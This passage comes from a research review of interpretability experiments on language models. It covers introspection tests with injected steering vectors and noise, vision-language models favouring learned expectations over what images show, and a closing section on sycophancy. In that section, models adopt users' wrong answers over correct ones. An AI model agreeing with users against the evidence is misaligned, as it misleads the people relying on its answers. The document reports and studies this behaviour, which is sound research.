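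Sridharan measured log-odds in 14 open models. On average, injection shifted the log-odds for the question about injections and for questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" by almost the same amount, with a difference of 0.013. However, the difference ranged from +4.14 to −2.83 between models, so some models treated the two kinds of question very differently. In several models, injection also shifted answers to questions such as "Is the Earth round?" towards "no", which the hypothesis predicts but a general bias towards "yes" does not.

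Sridharan's mismatch test uses meaningful vectors as a control. Sridharan asked models whether they detected a thought about oceans, then injected either "oceans" or a very different concept, such as "masquerades". No model said "yes" reliably more often when the concepts matched. Like the wrong guesses of "apple", this suggests that the reports don't depend on the content of the injection, but the models may still have detected a disturbance.

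Shrinking log-odds can move the probability of "yes" toward 50% but never above it, so it can't explain why a model reports most injections. It also doesn't predict the direction in which answers to "Was this a control trial?" shifted in some of the models.

### Stopping before the question

*Introspection or entropy?* left the steering vector on while the model answered. One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) replied that this adds noise and lets the vector supply the concept's name. *Latent Introspection* steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first message and a fixed reply, then removed the vector before asking the model whether it had detected an injection. Any effect on the answer had to come from the stored activations of the earlier turn.

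With a plain prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, injection raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and answer probabilities on questions with an obvious answer changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The obvious questions are a poor control because, as Sridharan notes, a shift in log-odds can barely change a probability that starts near zero. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 in log-odds, but the same shift from 0.001% would reach only 0.08%. Questions on which the model was less certain, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a better control. Answers to those shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under several prompts they shifted more than answers to the question about injections.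 General uncertainty may therefore account for part of the effect.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. It had to answer with a number from a shuffled list, so a tendency to say the concept's name could not produce the right answer. With the same document, the model's activations near the output contained 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them. Attention heads might, for example, match leftover content about programming to the word "programming" in the list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and note that the model identified concepts best under a prompt where it detected injections no better than chance.

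In another experiment, Lindsey injected a vector only at earlier positions. Lindsey gave Claude a sentence unrelated to bread, set its reply to "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident, but did so less often if the vector for "bread" had been added before the reply. Adding the vector during the later question didn't have a similar effect. This is better evidence that the answer depended on the earlier activations, because the vector's position mattered and "bread" was not an answer to the question.

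### Noise instead of meaning

A steering vector can favour the word that happens to be the right answer. Noise avoids this problem because it contains no concept for the model to name. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues gave four models two sentences and disturbed the models' activations on one of them. They used either dropout, which sets random entries to zero and enlarges the rest, or Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to each entry. The models then had to say whether the disturbed sentence was A or B. All four reached about 80% accuracy or more, and the two Qwen models reached 100%.

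A model might choose a disturbed sentence whatever the question. To test this, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed one of two sentences and asked which was about a given topic, such as animals. A model that always chose the disturbed sentence would have been right half the time, but accuracy stayed above 95% over a range of disturbance strengths at which the models could also locate the disturbance. For Llama 3.1 8B with Gaussian noise, this range ran only from a standard deviation of 0.010 to 0.011.

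The models had much more trouble identifying the kind of disturbance. Qwen3-32B strongly preferred the answer "dropout". At the lowest strengths, it answered "noise" on 4.3% of noise trials and, assuming it always gave one of the two answers, on 3.8% of dropout trials, for a d' of about 0.1. At the highest strengths, the rates were 15.5% and 0.8%, for a d' of about 1.4. Accuracy on noise trials was still very low, but the model's answers had begun to vary with the type of disturbance. The other models didn't show this pattern without examples.

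In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used vectors that carry a meaning but asked for answers that don't name it. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model for the position's label, or "none". They scored only the first word of the answer. Three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. But when the labels were shuffled digits, Llama 3.1 8B falsely named a position in 87% of runs without an injection.

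Random vectors of the same length produced below-chance accuracy in Zou and colleagues' experiment, although Fornasiere and colleagues' noise was easy to locate. This could be because the noise affected whole sentences at every layer, while Zou and colleagues changed one position at one layer and counted "none" as an error.

Zou and colleagues also found that one group of attention heads affected whether the models reported an injection, while another affected which position they named. When the researchers combined the first group's outputs from an injection at one position with the second group's outputs from an injection at another, the models named the second group's position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first group's in 3% to 5%. This is causal evidence that detecting a change and describing it can depend on different parts of a model, as the priming experiment suggested.

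### Detecting an injection or detecting something odd

A model that can tell injection from no injection may only be responding to anything unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* with prompts that told the model it was obsessed with a concept, which put the concept into the text without directly changing the activations. When the only options were an injection or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often reported an injection after these prompts too. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, they could not reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections.

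This is strong evidence that a model's report of an injection does not prove it knows where the disturbance came from. It is weaker evidence that the model has no access to its internal state. Telling a model to think about a concept also strengthens that concept in its activations, so prompts and vectors may create similar states. Some models strongly preferred one option in the three-way test, which could have hidden a small ability to tell prompts from vectors.

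Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes. In one experiment, researchers had labelled sentences according to a model's activations, shown the model some examples and asked it to predict the label of a new sentence. Simple classifiers that received only the initial word vectors did about as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. The model could therefore have learned a pattern in the text without monitoring its activations.

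They argue that even a task that requires information from the activations would not establish metacognition, because every answer a language model gives depends on its activations. A model that classifies a review as positive uses an internal representation of the review's tone, but it need not represent that it has one. For strong claims about introspection, they want evidence of a separate process that takes the model's own processing as its input. A test for a top-down effect doesn't require evidence of such a process, because an expectation could change how a model represents a bird even if the model cannot report the change. The model could also report a change that never occurred.

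## Images that contradict what a model expects

A steering vector or a leading word can supply an answer directly, which makes the model's answer hard to interpret. Pictures that contradict a learned expectation avoid this problem. The visual evidence and the expectation favour different answers, and researchers can strengthen or weaken either one.

Vankadaru and DuTell collected 2,320 such conflicts, including scenes that defy common sense, like the pirate's eagle, and objects with the wrong colour or size. They counted a picture as a conflict for a model only if the model gave the expected answer without the picture. Their main results cover eleven open models, each tested on about 400 conflicts from a collection called WHOOPS. The models gave the answer the picture supports, rather than the expected one, in 64% to 82% of these conflicts.

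### Clarity and the strength of the expectation

To find out what decides the outcome, Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the pictures or added noise in steps. They measured the strength of each expectation as the log-odds of the expected answer when the model saw no picture. They then fitted this formula for each model:

log-odds of an image-based answer = a · log τ − b · π + c

Here τ is the clarity of the picture, which is 1 for an untouched picture and 1/(1 + σ²) after a blur of strength σ. The strength of the expectation is π, and a and b are the weights of clarity and expectation. In LLaVA-1.5, a was 0.31 and b was 0.22, so a blur with σ = 3 lowers the log-odds by about 0.7, as does increasing π by 3.

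Both weights were reliably above zero in ten of the eleven models. In Gemma 3, the estimated weight of the expectation was positive but not reliably above zero. In three models, the researchers also added a prefix that strengthened or weakened the expectation for the same picture, and the answers moved in the predicted direction. Three commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also relied less on blurred or noisy pictures.

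A test that uses blurred pictures works only if the blur remains after the model's own preprocessing. Three of the open models shrink every picture to a small fixed size, which removes most of the blur from a large original. The weight of clarity in these models was between −0.01 and 0.07 when Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the full-size pictures, and between 0.31 and 0.33 when they shrank the pictures before blurring them.

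The two influences added up in log-odds, with no detectable interaction. An interaction term stayed within the researchers' preset bound in 11 of 13 fits, and including it did not improve predictions for new items. Where the researchers blurred the images at a fixed input size, the strongest blur reduced the share of image-based answers by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the expectation was weak, medium or strong.

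### What the missing interaction shows

Suppose a clear picture adds 3 to the log-odds of "eagle" and a blurred one adds 1. A weak expectation of a parrot subtracts 1, and a strong one subtracts 2. The strong expectation might do nothing else, or it might also make the model use the picture half as much:

| | Clear picture | Blurred picture | Cost of the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak expectation | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 |
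| Strong expectation, picture used as before | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 |
| Strong expectation, picture used half as much | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | 1 |

If strong expectations made models use pictures much less, blurring the pictures would have less effect when the expectation is strong. The lack of an interaction between blur and expectation strength is therefore evidence against this version of the attention explanation. It is also what we would expect if models combine evidence and expectation roughly according to Bayes' rule.

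The formula does not show where in the network the expectation enters, because a uniform shift at the bird's position would give the same sums as a bias at the answer position. A model might also halve the weight it gives every surprising picture, however strong the expectation, and the only change in the formula would be a smaller *a*.

The test was also not very sensitive. Clarity and expectation together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in answers to new items, so other differences between pictures could hide a moderate interaction. And most of the comparison was between different items, which may differ in more than the strength of the expectation.

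### The contradicting object and its route to the answer

Only one object in the picture of the pirate contradicts the expectation. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred only that object, the log-odds of the image-based answer fell by between 0.59 and 1.91. In ten of the eleven models, degrading the object had a larger effect than degrading the rest of the picture. Removing the colour from an equal area elsewhere changed the log-odds by at most 0.13. When the whole picture was blurred, restoring only the object raised the share of image-based answers by 10 to 35 points.

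No edit to a clear picture increased the share of answers based on the image. The researchers had predicted that sharpening the object or raising its contrast would do so, but the prediction failed in all nine models they tested. Cropping the picture to the object reduced the share in eight of the nine. So when a model's answer contradicts a clear picture, poor visibility of the object is probably not the reason.

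They then traced how the evidence reaches the answer. They ran each model on a picture and on a greyscale copy, and inserted activations from the greyscale run into the original run, one band of layers at a time. In the first layers, replacing the picture's activations reproduced the whole effect of losing the colour. In the last layers, replacing the activations at the answer position reproduced most or all of it. The two replacements had equal effects at 53% to 74% of the network's depth.

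Information from the picture had to cross to the answer at some depth. The experiment shows what that depth was, and that it was about the same when the picture and the expectation agreed, so models don't seem to need a special mechanism for conflicts. But the two runs differed only in the picture, so the experiment traced the path of the visual evidence, not of the expectation. Tracing the expectation would require swapping activations between runs with the same picture and different prefixes.

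Vankadaru and DuTell also found attention heads that write the evidence into the answer. Removing the 20 strongest reversed 4% to 25% of image-based answers in seven of the eight kinds of model they compared, while removing random heads reversed at most 6.5%. Tripling these heads' departures from their average output recovered only 12% to 33% of the cases in which the expectation had won. If the evidence had arrived at full strength and narrowly lost, we would expect a larger recovery. The recovery rate doesn't show whether the heads carried little evidence in those cases, which would mean that the model made little use of the object, or the expectation won by a wide margin.

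They also removed 256 directions from the activations at the picture's positions in three LLaVA models. This reversed 34% to 42% of image-based answers but only 3% to 5% of expected ones. The difference does not show that the expected answers were independent of what was at those positions, such as parrot-related content, because every conflict is a case where the model gives the expected answer without a picture. A model that had misrepresented the eagle as a parrot would still say "parrot" after losing the picture.

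An "expectation" can also be a response bias rather than knowledge about things like pirates or strawberries. On a set of yes-or-no questions about ordinary photographs, the same three models were 22 to 37 points less accurate when the photograph contradicted the answer they gave without seeing it. That answer was mostly a default "yes" or "no". On these questions, the relevant object no longer mattered more than the rest of the picture.

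### The true count inside the model

Several experiments have tested whether models that give the expected answer still represent the correct one internally. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one with a third leg added. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the altered ones. It gave the same answer for both pictures in 131 of the 138 pairs where it had counted the ordinary one correctly.

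Zhou and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict the count from the activations at the last position of the prompt. They then tested altered pictures for which the model had given the expected count, considering only intermediate layers whose probes were over 90% accurate on new examples. In 49.8% of these cases, at least one of those probes gave the true count a probability above 50%. The figure for the 7-billion-parameter version was 62.5%. Later layers favoured the expected count.

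So in many errors, the true count remained in the picture's activations and reached the position that produces the answer. The percentages are slightly too high, because a probe only had to succeed at one of many layers. In the remaining cases, the model may have represented the count poorly, or in a form the probes missed.

The researchers also tested whether the model used this information. They took activations at the last position from the altered picture's run and inserted them into the ordinary picture's run, one layer at a time. This had little effect through the middle layers, even though probes could read the count there. The effect jumped from 0.07 to 0.23 in log-odds at layer 27 of 36, during the step where attention heads bring in information from other positions. Layer 27 is 75% of the way through the network. In the larger Qwen2.5-VL that Vankadaru and DuTell tested, the evidence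 moved to the answer position at a similar depth, 73%.

Replacing the activations after the last layer transfers everything the extra leg contributed to the answer, and this moved the log-odds by only 0.30 on average. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is right nine times out of ten adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds of the correct count. If the model had used such evidence fully and then added a strong preference for two legs, changing the picture should have moved the log-odds by about 4.4, because the evidence would switch from favouring one count to favouring the other. Even if only half the pictures provided evidence that good, the average should have been around 2.2. A response bias alone therefore does not explain the small effect, and the model apparently made little use of the extra leg.

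This neglect of the image can go unnoticed when the expected answer is right. Zhou and colleagues blurred pictures from twelve standard tests in seven steps, until outlines were unrecognisable. Between 29% and 48% of answers never changed, depending on the model. On one test of whether an object is present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the unchanged answers were correct.

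Asking a model about the same picture in several ways is a simpler method of looking for evidence that it has but doesn't use. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models complete captions such as "Some women are playing ___ on the beach" for a picture in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. They also asked the models who was playing what. When a model answered all these questions correctly, it still chose the wrong word for the caption in 2% to 10% of cases. This happened slightly more often when the text alone very strongly favoured the wrong word.

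Models therefore sometimes make an error while getting everything else right, but such errors seem to be a minority. Four models were asked about false pairings, such as whether the women were playing volleyball. They answered only 16% to 30% of these questions correctly when they wrongly gave the expected word, compared with 53% to 61% when they overcame the expectation. The right answer was always "no", so a preference for "yes" could explain some of the failures. Fang and colleagues' questions cannot distinguish that preference from a confused representation of who was doing what.

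### Questions about the usual colour

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a much stronger effect. They showed five models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. They then identified the 2.5% to 4.8% of attention heads that mattered most to the difference between the two answers. Removing these heads at the last position switched 68% to 96% of the knowledge-based answers to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers based on the picture.

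However, the answers based on knowledge were correct, because the question asked for the usual colour. Removing the heads made these answers wrong. The models had the opposite problem to the one with the pirate. When shown a recoloured picture, they named the usual colour correctly only 18% to 56% of the time, compared with 92% to 96% for an ordinary picture.

The two questions differ in relevance, in the sense used earlier for attention. The word "usually" makes the picture irrelevant to the answer, but it does not make any colour more probable for this strawberry. The heads may therefore help a model follow an instruction to ignore the picture, but they need not be responsible when a model ignores a picture it was supposed to describe.

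The way Lietzow and colleagues chose the heads also contributed to the asymmetry. They compared two questions about the same picture, which favours heads that respond to the question. When they compared two pictures under the same question, removing the heads chosen this way changed 1.8% to 40.6% of image-based answers. On a small set of conflicts from WHOOPS (17 to 33 per model), removing heads chosen by the original method changed 38% to 59% of knowledge-based answers and 4% to 14% of image-based ones.

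The experiment does show that the colour in the picture remained available while the model gave a different answer. It also gives a real example of why attention weights are a poor measure of selective attention. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the share of these heads' attention that went to the picture was 0.19 to 0.24 higher when the question was about the picture. In PaliGemma it hardly changed, although the heads mattered just as much, so the difference must have come from the information they carried.

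### The Watanabe illusion

*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can represent a picture correctly but overwrite the right answer just before giving it. The picture shows a short sloping line inside a circle at the lower left and a column of 11 dots at the right edge. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. Only six of the 131 people tested chose that dot, and the average answer was dot 4.65, counting from the top. Five vision-language models also answered too low.

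Linear probes on the output of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's vision encoder recovered the angle of the line with an average error of about 2 degrees, and the dot the line pointed to with an error of 0.6 to 0.7 dots. The model's answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and 5.6 when it counted from the bottom.

Watanabe and colleagues also used the logit lens to see which digit was most probable at each layer of the language model. When the answer began "The line would hit the", the probability of "1" rose to about 0.4 to 0.5 in layers 35 to 45 of 64. It then fell to 0.04 by the last layer, where "5" was the most probable digit at 0.29. When the answer began "The topmost dot is the", "1" remained the most probable digit and ended at 0.94. They conclude that the late layers replace the correct answer with a human-like one when the model makes a visual judgment.

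The weakness of this argument is that the correct answer was "1" every time. The digit might have risen in the middle layers because the model had computed where the line goes, or because numbers often begin with "1" and the model had not yet arrived at an answer. "1" is also the first digit of 10 and 11, which Qwen models write one digit at a time. The control sentences do not help separate these explanations, because "The topmost dot is the" leads to "1" whatever the picture shows, and the third sentence, "The number five is the", contains its own answer.

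A picture whose line points to dot 4 would settle whether the model finds the right dot in its middle layers and then loses it, or defaults to "1". In the first case "4" would rise in those layers, and in the second "1" would still rise. Watanabe and colleagues recommend pictures in which the correct dot lies in the middle of the column.

The final answer may be a default too. If a model has picked out one dot, its counts to that dot from the top and from the bottom should add up to 12. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's average answers were 5.22 and 5.40, which add up to 10.62. Its errors of 4.2 dots from the top and 5.6 from the bottom are very close to the 4 and 6 that would result from always answering "5". Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 7.10 and 5.00, which add up to 12.10, so it may well have picked out a dot, but the researchers could not examine its activations.

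A preference for "5" would also explain why warnings had so little effect. Telling Qwen that the picture was an illusion, or asking it to ignore prior knowledge, moved its average answer by no more than 0.25 dots. Only giving it the correct answer, or a hint against the usual one, made a clear difference.

The comparison between the probes and the model's answers is also uneven. The probes were built from 68 pictures, with four variants of each of 17 angles. Each probe was trained on 67 pictures and tested on the one left out, so its training set included three pictures with the same angle as the test picture. A probe could do well by matching the test picture to those three, without doing anything like extending the line. The results show that the encoder preserves the line's angle, which is evidence against damage at that stage, but they don't show that the model ever worked out which dot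 was right.

### Redirecting a model with examples

The best case for the attention explanation comes from solved examples. Wang and colleagues found that these make models much more accurate on altered pictures, but a weaker bias towards the usual answer could also produce that gain. Their results on animal colours allow a rough test of this possibility. With 16 examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 70.0% to 96.7% on recoloured animals and fell from 91.7% to 87.9% on ordinary ones.

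Naming the usual colour counts as a hit when the animal has that colour and as a false alarm when it does not. If the model named the usual colour whenever it was wrong about a recoloured animal, its false-alarm rate fell from 30.0% to 3.3%. In that case, the criterion moved away from the usual colour, from −0.43 to 0.33, but d' also rose from 1.9 to 3.0. Under the equal-variance assumption, a weaker bias cannot explain the rise in d', so the examples must also have helped the model use what it saw. The calculation is approximate, because the model could choose among more than two colours.

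Control experiments rule out some simpler explanations. When blank images replaced the example pictures, accuracy was lower than with no examples, so the example answers and format alone could not explain the improvement. Examples of identifying colors in recolored animals improved the same model's leg counting by only 2.5 points, compared with 22.3 for examples of counting.

Wang and colleagues observed attention shift away from the animal's identity and towards its colour or legs. They expressed attention as shares of the picture's total, so a fall in one place had to produce a rise elsewhere. That constraint alone does not explain the shift, because in the 32-billion-parameter model the average rise on the relevant parts was almost seven times that on the rest of the picture.

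Blocking attention to the animal's identity, without giving the models any examples, raised leg-counting accuracy across ordinary and altered pictures combined from 32.1% to 46.3% in Qwen3-VL 32B and from 40.9% to 58.8% in Gemma 4 31B. Blocking the same number of unrelated parts lowered accuracy in both models. This shows that the parts labelled "peacock" contribute to the error, but it fits two explanations. Blocking them may have left the model to rely on the legs, or it may have removed the source of the expectation, leaving less bias for the same evidence to overcome.

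In one variant, the prompt stated the expectation, for instance that dogs typically have four legs. Accuracy on leg counting fell from 33.0% to 28.9%. Sixteen examples still raised it to 51.0%, almost as high as they did without the statement.

Examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with animals that had fewer, and they did not reliably improve counting of 8 to 16 plain shapes. The model probably lacked an accurate count to use for those pictures.

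### Ambiguous figures

An ambiguous figure has no correct answer for an expectation to override, so even a small influence can show up in what a model reports. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) showed five LLaVA models the duck-rabbit drawing. Because the models' training data may include descriptions of that drawing, the researchers also generated 50 new figures that look like one animal or the other depending on how they are turned.

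Adding "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" to the question made the models more likely to report a rabbit. The same cues had almost no effect when the picture showed only the other animal. Takatsuki and colleagues infer that the cues influence a competition between the interpretations a picture supports, rather than simply prompting the models to say "rabbit".

However, a simple response bias would produce the same pattern. The probability of "rabbit" starts near zero for a clear picture of a duck, so the same shift in log-odds barely changes it, as in the injection experiments. To show that the cue's effect depends on ambiguity, an experimenter would have to find a smaller shift in log-odds for the clear picture than for the ambiguous one.

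The internal evidence also supports a bias. If the cue made the model attend to the rabbit's mouth instead of the duck's beak, it would have to change how the text positions select information from the picture. Takatsuki and colleagues replaced the text positions' query vectors, which control this selection in each attention calculation, with those from a run with an uninformative cue. This removed only about 3% of the cue's effect. In LLaVA's usual prompt format, the picture also comes before the question, so a cue in the question cannot change the activations at the picture's positions.

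Information about the cue reached the last position of LLaVA-1.5-7B mainly in layers 15 to 20. In the same model, Vankadaru and DuTell found that the evidence from the picture reached the answer position at around layer 20. The cue and the picture therefore seem to combine at the answer position, where the cue biases the answer. When the figure was turned, by contrast, the reported animal changed together with the number of places in the picture where the logit lens showed a bird or a rabbit.

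The patching results may not apply to every cue. Takatsuki and colleagues illustrate them with the first-letter cue, which gives information about the answer's spelling but not about what the picture is likely to show. Such a cue is unlikely to change how the model processes the picture. The cue "It's Easter" is closer to a real expectation and might work differently.

### Which explanation fits which error

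We can distinguish between the explanations by changing the picture while keeping the expectation the same. If the representation is damaged, a probe cannot recover the change. If the model makes little use of the representation, a probe recovers the change but the log-odds barely move. If only the answer is biased, the log-odds move a lot without crossing zero.

By this standard, Qwen2.5-VL-3B makes many of its leg-counting errors because it makes little use of a count it represents, though some may come from a poor representation. The gains from solved examples also support this explanation. A response bias better explains the cued duck-rabbit results. The WHOOPS conflicts are harder to classify. Blurring the object changes the log-odds considerably on average, so the models do use the object, but these averages include the many pictures for which the models gave the image-based answer.

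None of these experiments shows that a learned expectation distorts how a model represents a picture, but most of them would not have detected such a distortion. If a probe can recover the third leg from the model's activations, the information is still there, but the expectation may still have changed the activations in other ways. A researcher could test this by putting the same eagle on a pirate's shoulder and on a falconer's arm, then checking whether a probe trained on birds in neutral settings rates the eagle as more parrot-like on the pirate's shoulder.

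## A user's stated opinion: changed belief or changed answer

Suppose a model answers D to a multiple-choice question, but answers B when the user adds "I believe the answer is B". If the user is wrong, researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

A user's stated opinion is a hard case because it can affect the answer in three ways at once, some legitimate and some not. People who state an opinion are usually right more often than chance, so the opinion is evidence that may justify a change in the model's belief. It also indicates which answer the user wants to hear. Finally, it puts the user's choice, such as "B", into the prompt, which may make that option more available, as the word "bread" did in the injection experiments.

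We can calculate how much the evidence should count. Suppose a question has four options, and the user is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. The statement "B" then raises the log-odds of B against D by

ln[r / ((1 − r)/3)] = ln[3r / (1 − r)]

This is zero for a user who guesses (r = 0.25). If the model is 90% sure of D and divides the rest evenly among the other three options, D is 27 times as probable as B. The model should then switch to B only if the user is right more than 90% of the time.

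The three explanations make different predictions:

| The opinion works as | Answers | Probe for the claim's truth | Same opinion from a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Shift more for reliable sources | Moves towards the claim | Same effect if equally credible |
| A sign of the wanted answer | Shift mainly when the user will see them | Unchanged | Little effect, unless it hints at the user's view |
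| An available word | Shift towards whatever option the prompt names | Unchanged, apart from added cue content | Same effect |

The truth probe is less decisive than the table suggests, because its reading can reverse during a conversation in which the model may only be playing a role.

### The same opinion from different people

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models, most with about 7 billion parameters, on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user said they believed a randomly chosen wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

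In another condition, the users also described themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts. Six of the seven models agreed with beginners at least as often as with experts. If the models had treated the opinion as evidence, we would expect them to agree with experts more often. When the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else ("they believe"), agreement fell in every model, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Both results fit the idea that the models gave the answer the user seemed to want.

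Wang and colleagues' third-person results count against their conclusion that models ignore expertise because they don't represent it. In the four instruction-tuned models, agreement was 6 to 11 points higher when the other person was an expert rather than a beginner. These models could evidently use expertise, but did so only for people other than the user.

The remaining three were base models, so pleasing the user is a poor explanation for their answers. One of them, Falcon 7B, agreed with about 90% of the wrong opinions. It may have just repeated the option the prompt supplied.

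Stronger models seem to weigh sources more sensibly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) with wrong claims from various sources. The models followed a user more often than a neutral third party, but less often than an expert or a reference work. They also followed a source more often when its stated record was more accurate. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

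They also varied whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. This checks for the model equivalent of demand effects in human studies. The user's opinion had about the same effect in both conditions, which suggests that the models were not simply performing for the user. But both prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have discouraged flattery. If the models learned from human approval to agree with users, they might also keep agreeing when the user won't see the answer.

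*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a much larger effect of the conversational setting. On the topics that produced sycophancy, the model agreed 93% of the time when the prompt set up a casual chat with a friend. It agreed 5% of the time with no such persona and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. The user's opinion was equally good evidence in all three cases, so here the model was probably responding to the kind of answer the conversation called for.

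A low rate of agreement with users doesn't necessarily show good judgment. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most studies report a single rate of changed answers, which doesn't separate corrections from mistakes. In Shapira and colleagues' comparison, where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

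### Measuring belief change against a Bayesian standard

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measure how far an opinion shifts the probabilities a model states. Suppose the question is whether it was moral for Anna to skip a friend's wedding (X), and the evidence is that she supports three children and can't take more days off work (E). The researchers ask the model for its probability of X, and for the probability of E if X is true and if X is false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to X after learning E:

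P*(X | E) = P(E | X) · P(X) / [P(E | X) · P(X) + P(E | not X) · P(not X)]

If the model's answers are 40%, 60% and 30%, the result is 57%. The researchers compare this standard with the probability the model states in three versions of the prompt. The abstract version says that E is known to be true. The third-party version says that a named person believes X because of E, and the user version replaces the name with "I".

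The effect of each step is the change in log-odds. If a model says 65% in the third-party version and 75% in the user version, the user step is

ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.48

The user step was positive in all six models the researchers compared before further training. It ranged from 0.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 in Llama 3.2 1B, where it roughly tripled the odds. In GPT-4o mini, the third-party step accounted for 0.32 of the total shift of 0.40, which means the model responded mostly to the fact that somebody held the opinion.

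The user step is the cleaner measurement because only the speaker changes. The third-party step adds an opinion, but it also presents the evidence as someone's reason instead of as a known fact. The effects of these two changes could cancel out, so a third-party step near zero doesn't show that the opinion had no effect.

The Bayesian standard includes the evidence about Anna's children but gives no weight to the fact that a person holds the opinion. A model that treats the opinion as mildly informative will therefore depart from the standard, even if doing so is reasonable. Atwell and colleagues find that the user's opinion increases the error when a model's estimate was already too high and usually reduces it when the estimate was too low. This follows almost automatically, since the opinion pushes estimates upwards in both cases.

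Comparing the user with a third party partly fills this gap, but there might be reasons for a model to give a user's opinion more weight than that of a stranger identified by first name. The method also cannot show where in the model the change occurs. Atwell and colleagues state that they don't assume the stated probabilities correspond to internal states.

### Late activations carry the coming answer

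To find where the opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the answer position at each layer. They rescaled the scores for the four options so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's option began to score higher than the others at around layer 19 of 32. When the user gave no opinion, the correct option came to score highest in the later layers.

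They also compared the lens's probabilities for all possible next words with and without the opinion in the prompt. The difference, measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence, stayed near zero through the middle layers and rose sharply only towards the end. They describe a two-stage process in which the model's preference shifts and its representations then diverge more deeply.

A single gradual shift could produce both curves. Rescaling makes a tiny lead among the four options look as large as a big one, whereas the divergence stays small until the model gives the option letters much of the probability. Both measures use the logit lens, so they track the answer the model is about to give. A larger divergence near the end may mean only that the two answers have become more definite.

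The patching experiment has the same weakness. Inserting the activation from the plain prompt into the opinion prompt at layer 32 reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. But layer 32 is the last layer before the output step, so the activation at the answer position already determines the answer, and swapping it amounts to swapping the answers. The 47% figure fits this explanation, because Llama agreed about as often (46% to 49%) when users stated an opinion and their level of expertise.

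Wang and colleagues observed that the correct option never established a strong lead when the user had stated an opinion. If the opinion had overridden knowledge that the model had already applied to the question, we would expect the correct option to take the lead and then lose it. The result fits better with the opinion redirecting the search for an answer, although the model might still represent the correct answer at other positions.

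Holding the answer fixed is one way to remove the confound. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, put an answer into the prompt and compared activations for the same question and answer with and without the user's opinion. The supplied answer is identical in both prompts, so it cannot cause the average difference in activations. The more common method compares agreeing and disagreeing answers while the opinion is present, so the direction it finds may represent the answer as well as the agreement.

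Hassani and colleagues also measured how far the user's opinion moved the log-odds towards the user's option. Telling the models to be objective increased this shift in all three models they tested, by 8% to 29%. If the models had merely been trying to give the answer the user wanted, a request for objectivity should have reduced the shift.

### The route from the opinion to the answer

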